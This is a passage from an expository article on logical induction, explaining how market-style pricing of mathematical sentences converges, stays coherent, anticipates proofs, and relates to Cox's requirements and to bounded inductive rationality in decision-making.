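The proof also gives a trader very little influence. Suppose the buyer of theorems is number 100 on the list. Its copy with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/2^101. The merged trader gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2 in total, so the proof guarantees only that this buyer's gains stay below 3 × 2^101 dollars, or about $7.6 × 10^30. Each share bought at 90 cents gains 10 cents, so this limit allows more than 10^31 such purchases before the price has to rise.

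### What the prices approach

The price of each sentence converges to a single value. Suppose instead that a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle and never risking more than 40. The restriction to one share matters here too, because a trader that bought ten shares in the first cycle, a hundred in the second and a thousand in the third would profit every time, but its possible losses would grow without limit.

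If the theory is consistent, the limiting values are also coherent. Theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever the theory proves that they are not both true. The proof uses one trader for each kind of violation. For example, if the price of "A or B" stayed 5 cents below the sum of the prices of A and B, a trader could buy one share of "A or B" and sell one share each of A and B every day. Once the list implies that A and B are not both true, the payoffs of these shares cancel in every remaining case, so the trader gains 5 cents a day without risk. Mercier and colleagues proved that no program can compute coherent probabilities for PA, so a logical inductor can only approach them.

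Sentences that the theory leaves undecided end up with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, and never spend more than a dollar in total. It would own more and more shares, and because no theorem ever refutes the sentence, it would always remain possible that each share was worth a dollar. The trader would exploit the market, so the price cannot approach 0. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price from approaching 1.

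The simpler an unrefuted sentence is, the further its limiting probability must stay from 0. If the shortest program that prints the sentence has length L, suitably measured, that probability is at least C/2^L, where C is the same positive constant for all sentences. An infinite list of axioms also has a positive probability of all being true, provided that they are consistent with the theory and a program can list them. This rules out treating each axiom of set theory as an independent coin toss, which would give the whole theory probability 0.

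A logical inductor therefore violates Gaifman's condition. "PA is consistent" is a statement about all proofs, and PA can verify each instance by checking one proof. But PA cannot prove the general statement if it is consistent, so the limiting probability stays below 1. The inductor does become confident in bounded versions of the statement. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases, long before anyone could check all those proofs. Like Mercier and colleagues, Garrabrant and colleagues give up Gaifman's condition so that a program can approach the limiting values.

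### Beliefs that run ahead of proof

Coherence in the limit is a weak property by itself. Demski's process also has it, and a reasoner could give every theorem the right probability in the limit by starting at 0 and changing to 1 once it found a proof. Logical inductors differ in that their prices become reasonable before the proofs are found.

The argument about the buyer of theorems proves one such result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If a program can write the nth theorem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, then a logical inductor's price for that theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program on n proves it. The inductor's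 price for the nth such sentence on day n therefore approaches 1, even if that run would take far more than n days.

Even if the reasoner has no idea which of the three outputs is correct, the sum of its day-n prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must approach 1 as n grows. If the prices kept adding up to $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each for that total and later owe exactly $1. The same argument applies to any linear inequality between truth values that an efficient program can list. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices will approach 3 even while the reasoner is still working out which three.

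Some sequences of sentences have no pattern that an efficient trader can find. For example, the nth sentence might claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can calculate it in time. The theorem for such sequences requires that each sentence be provable or refutable, that an efficient program can list the sentences, and that they look random with some frequency p. Looking random means that no efficient method of selecting or weighting the days, even one that uses the market's own prices, picks out sentences that are true with a different long-run frequency. Under these conditions, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

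For the digits, p would be 1/10. If the price kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy on those days. About a tenth of its shares would pay $1, so it would gain 2 cents a share on average. The price of each sentence still goes to 0 or 1 once the calculation is complete. The figure of 1/10 assumes that the digits of π meet the condition, which nobody has proved. Under a similar assumption about remote primes, the price of "this prime ends in 7" would approach 1/4, the robot's original probability.

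*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes an advantage of this approach over earlier models of bounded reasoners, which tended to treat the output of a fixed calculation as a random event. A logical inductor does not assume this, and its price stays near 1/10 only as long as no efficient trader can predict the digits better.

Even sensible prices can turn out to be poorly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether one remote digit of π is even, so 0.5 is a sensible price for each sentence. But after four blocks, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences have had the same truth value, although the reasoner priced all 1,111 at 0.5. The frequency of true sentences may never converge. The calibration theorem therefore guarantees,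 in general, only that the average error keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0. The error converges to 0 if the reasoner has enough time to learn each outcome before its next prediction.

### Cox's requirements, day by day and in the limit

Van Horn's requirements apply to a logical inductor in very different ways depending on whether one looks at a single day's prices or at their limiting values:

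| Requirement | On a single day | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| R1: one number for each proposition | Holds | Holds |
| R2: agreement with logic | Can fail, even for short tautologies | Holds for truth tables, first-order logic and arithmetic, if the theory includes them |
| R3: negation | Can fail | Holds, with S(x) = 1 − x |
| R4: a dense set of plausibilities | Not part of the criterion | Not part of the criterion |
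| R5: conjunction | Can fail | Holds, with F(x, y) = xy |

The requirement that beliefs agree with logic changes most. A logical inductor may price "A and B" at 0.3 and "B and A" at 0.6 on the same day, which R2.1 forbids. If an efficient program lists one equivalent pair for each day, the difference between the prices of that day's pair approaches 0 over time. In the limit, the two prices are equal for every provably equivalent pair, which is more than R2.1 requires.

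The clauses about added information depend on how one defines conditional probability. Garrabrant and colleagues divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B, and replace the result with 1 if it is larger than 1. Under R2.3, adding B and then C should have the same effect as adding "B and C". The two calculations use the prices of different sentences, such as "(A and C) and B" and "A and (B and C)", so they can disagree on a given day, but they agree in the limit. R2.4 also holds in the limit, because if "not A" has a probability below 1, then A has a positive probability, and conditioning on A gives another coherent function.

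The algorithm violates R3 in an especially simple way. Each day it gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences. So for all but finitely many sentences A, both A and "not A" have a price of 0, and their prices add up to 0 instead of 1.

R5 can fail because the price of "A and B" may be higher than the price of B. Suppose the reasoner has not yet learned how "and" affects these sentences, and prices the conjunction at 0.12 and B at 0.01. The conditional probability of A given B, which is the ratio of these prices, would then be 12. Replacing it with 1 gives a valid probability, but then the product rule fails, since 1 × 0.01 is not 0.12. Conditional prices capped at 1 in this way still form a logical inductor for the original theory with B added as an axiom.

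R4 has no counterpart because the dollar payment already fixes the scale, so the associativity equation isn't needed to recover it. Cox's requirements allow the squared probabilities 0.64 and 0.04 for A and "not A", but these fail as prices because a trader can buy both shares for 68 cents and be certain of a dollar. Logical induction therefore gives no independent reason to measure plausibility by probability. It does give a different reason to agree with logic: a reasoner who never stopped disagreeing with provable facts would lose unlimited amounts of money.

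### Finite time, slow convergence and cost

The criterion does not constrain prices on any finite set of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. A logical inductor would therefore remain one if every price on day 23 were changed to 0. This means the criterion does not help a robot that has ten seconds to bet on one prime, because the robot could give the digit 7 a probability of 1/4, 0.7 or 0 and still satisfy it.

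One can reply that traders can gain only a limited amount from a single bad day, so such a day is weak evidence about whether the reasoner's methods are sound. The algorithm also produces definite prices from the first day, but the early prices depend on the arbitrary order in which it lists the traders, so there is no special reason to think them reasonable.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to approach 1. Suppose a program could take any sentence A and any margin and name a day after which, if A is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of 1. One could then find out whether A is a theorem by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of A. The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the day named for that margin, on which A's price falls short of 1 by at least the margin. If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds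 and the second cannot. If A is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide whether each sentence is a theorem for a theory that includes arithmetic.

This result applies to every logical inductor. It rules out a single computable bound for all theorems, but not useful bounds for particular families of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days needed to converge, but they leave its size open. Mercier and colleagues' complaint that probabilities reached only in the limit are useless to finite beings therefore applies here too. Provability induction partly answers this complaint, because the prices of theorems become accurate long before their proofs are found, but the theorem does not specify when this starts.

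Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical inductors with Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out, but whose basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in practical statistics. The comparison supports the theory as a source of ideas. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that, as a theory of bounded reasoners, logical induction lacks upper bounds on what such a reasoner can do and effective estimates of how much computation a task will take.

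Another weakness is that a logical inductor's changes in belief are hard to trace. When a coherent reasoner conditions on new evidence, one can trace each new probability to the old ones, but a logical inductor's price moves because the algorithm has found new prices at which a huge mixture of traders cannot profit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that this mechanism is "not very transparent" and leave open the possibility of a more principled account of individual updates.

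### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor eventually assigns a probability to every sentence, whether or not a decision depends on it, so it does not meet Savage's request for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar approach to choices instead of probabilities. They argue that assuming logical omniscience is unrealistic and also leads to contradictions when the agent's surroundings can contain a description of the agent itself.

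In their theory, a hypothesis consists of recommended actions and a promised reward for following them. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver high rewards as promised. Suppose an agent can choose each day between 15 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if a new remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket, with a promised reward of 50 cents on average. If the digits look random, tests will return only about 10 cents on average, so the agent has no reason to follow it. Another hypothesis recommends the 15 cents, with a promised reward of exactly 15 cents, which the agent receives whenever it follows the recommendation. The agent can therefore learn to take the 15 cents without assigning a probability to any digit.

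An agent can test infinitely often while testing rarely. If it tests on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, the fraction of days spent testing approaches zero. Like the criterion for logical inductors, this condition does not constrain any finite set of days. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider several such agents playing against one another, and prove a folk theorem about the strategies they can converge to. In game theory, folk theorems describe the often wide range of outcomes that repeated play can sustain.

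An agent may also have to predict what an unfamiliar program will do before it can prove anything about the program. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on such problems, describes logical induction as one answer. The available theorems concern long series of programs. If an efficient method lists programs that all eventually halt, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth program halts" approaches 1 as n grows, however long the programs run. If none of the listed programs halts, the inductor may never become certain of this, because the theory may be unable to prove it. But for any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0. These guarantees don't cover an agent that meets just one program and must respond to it today.
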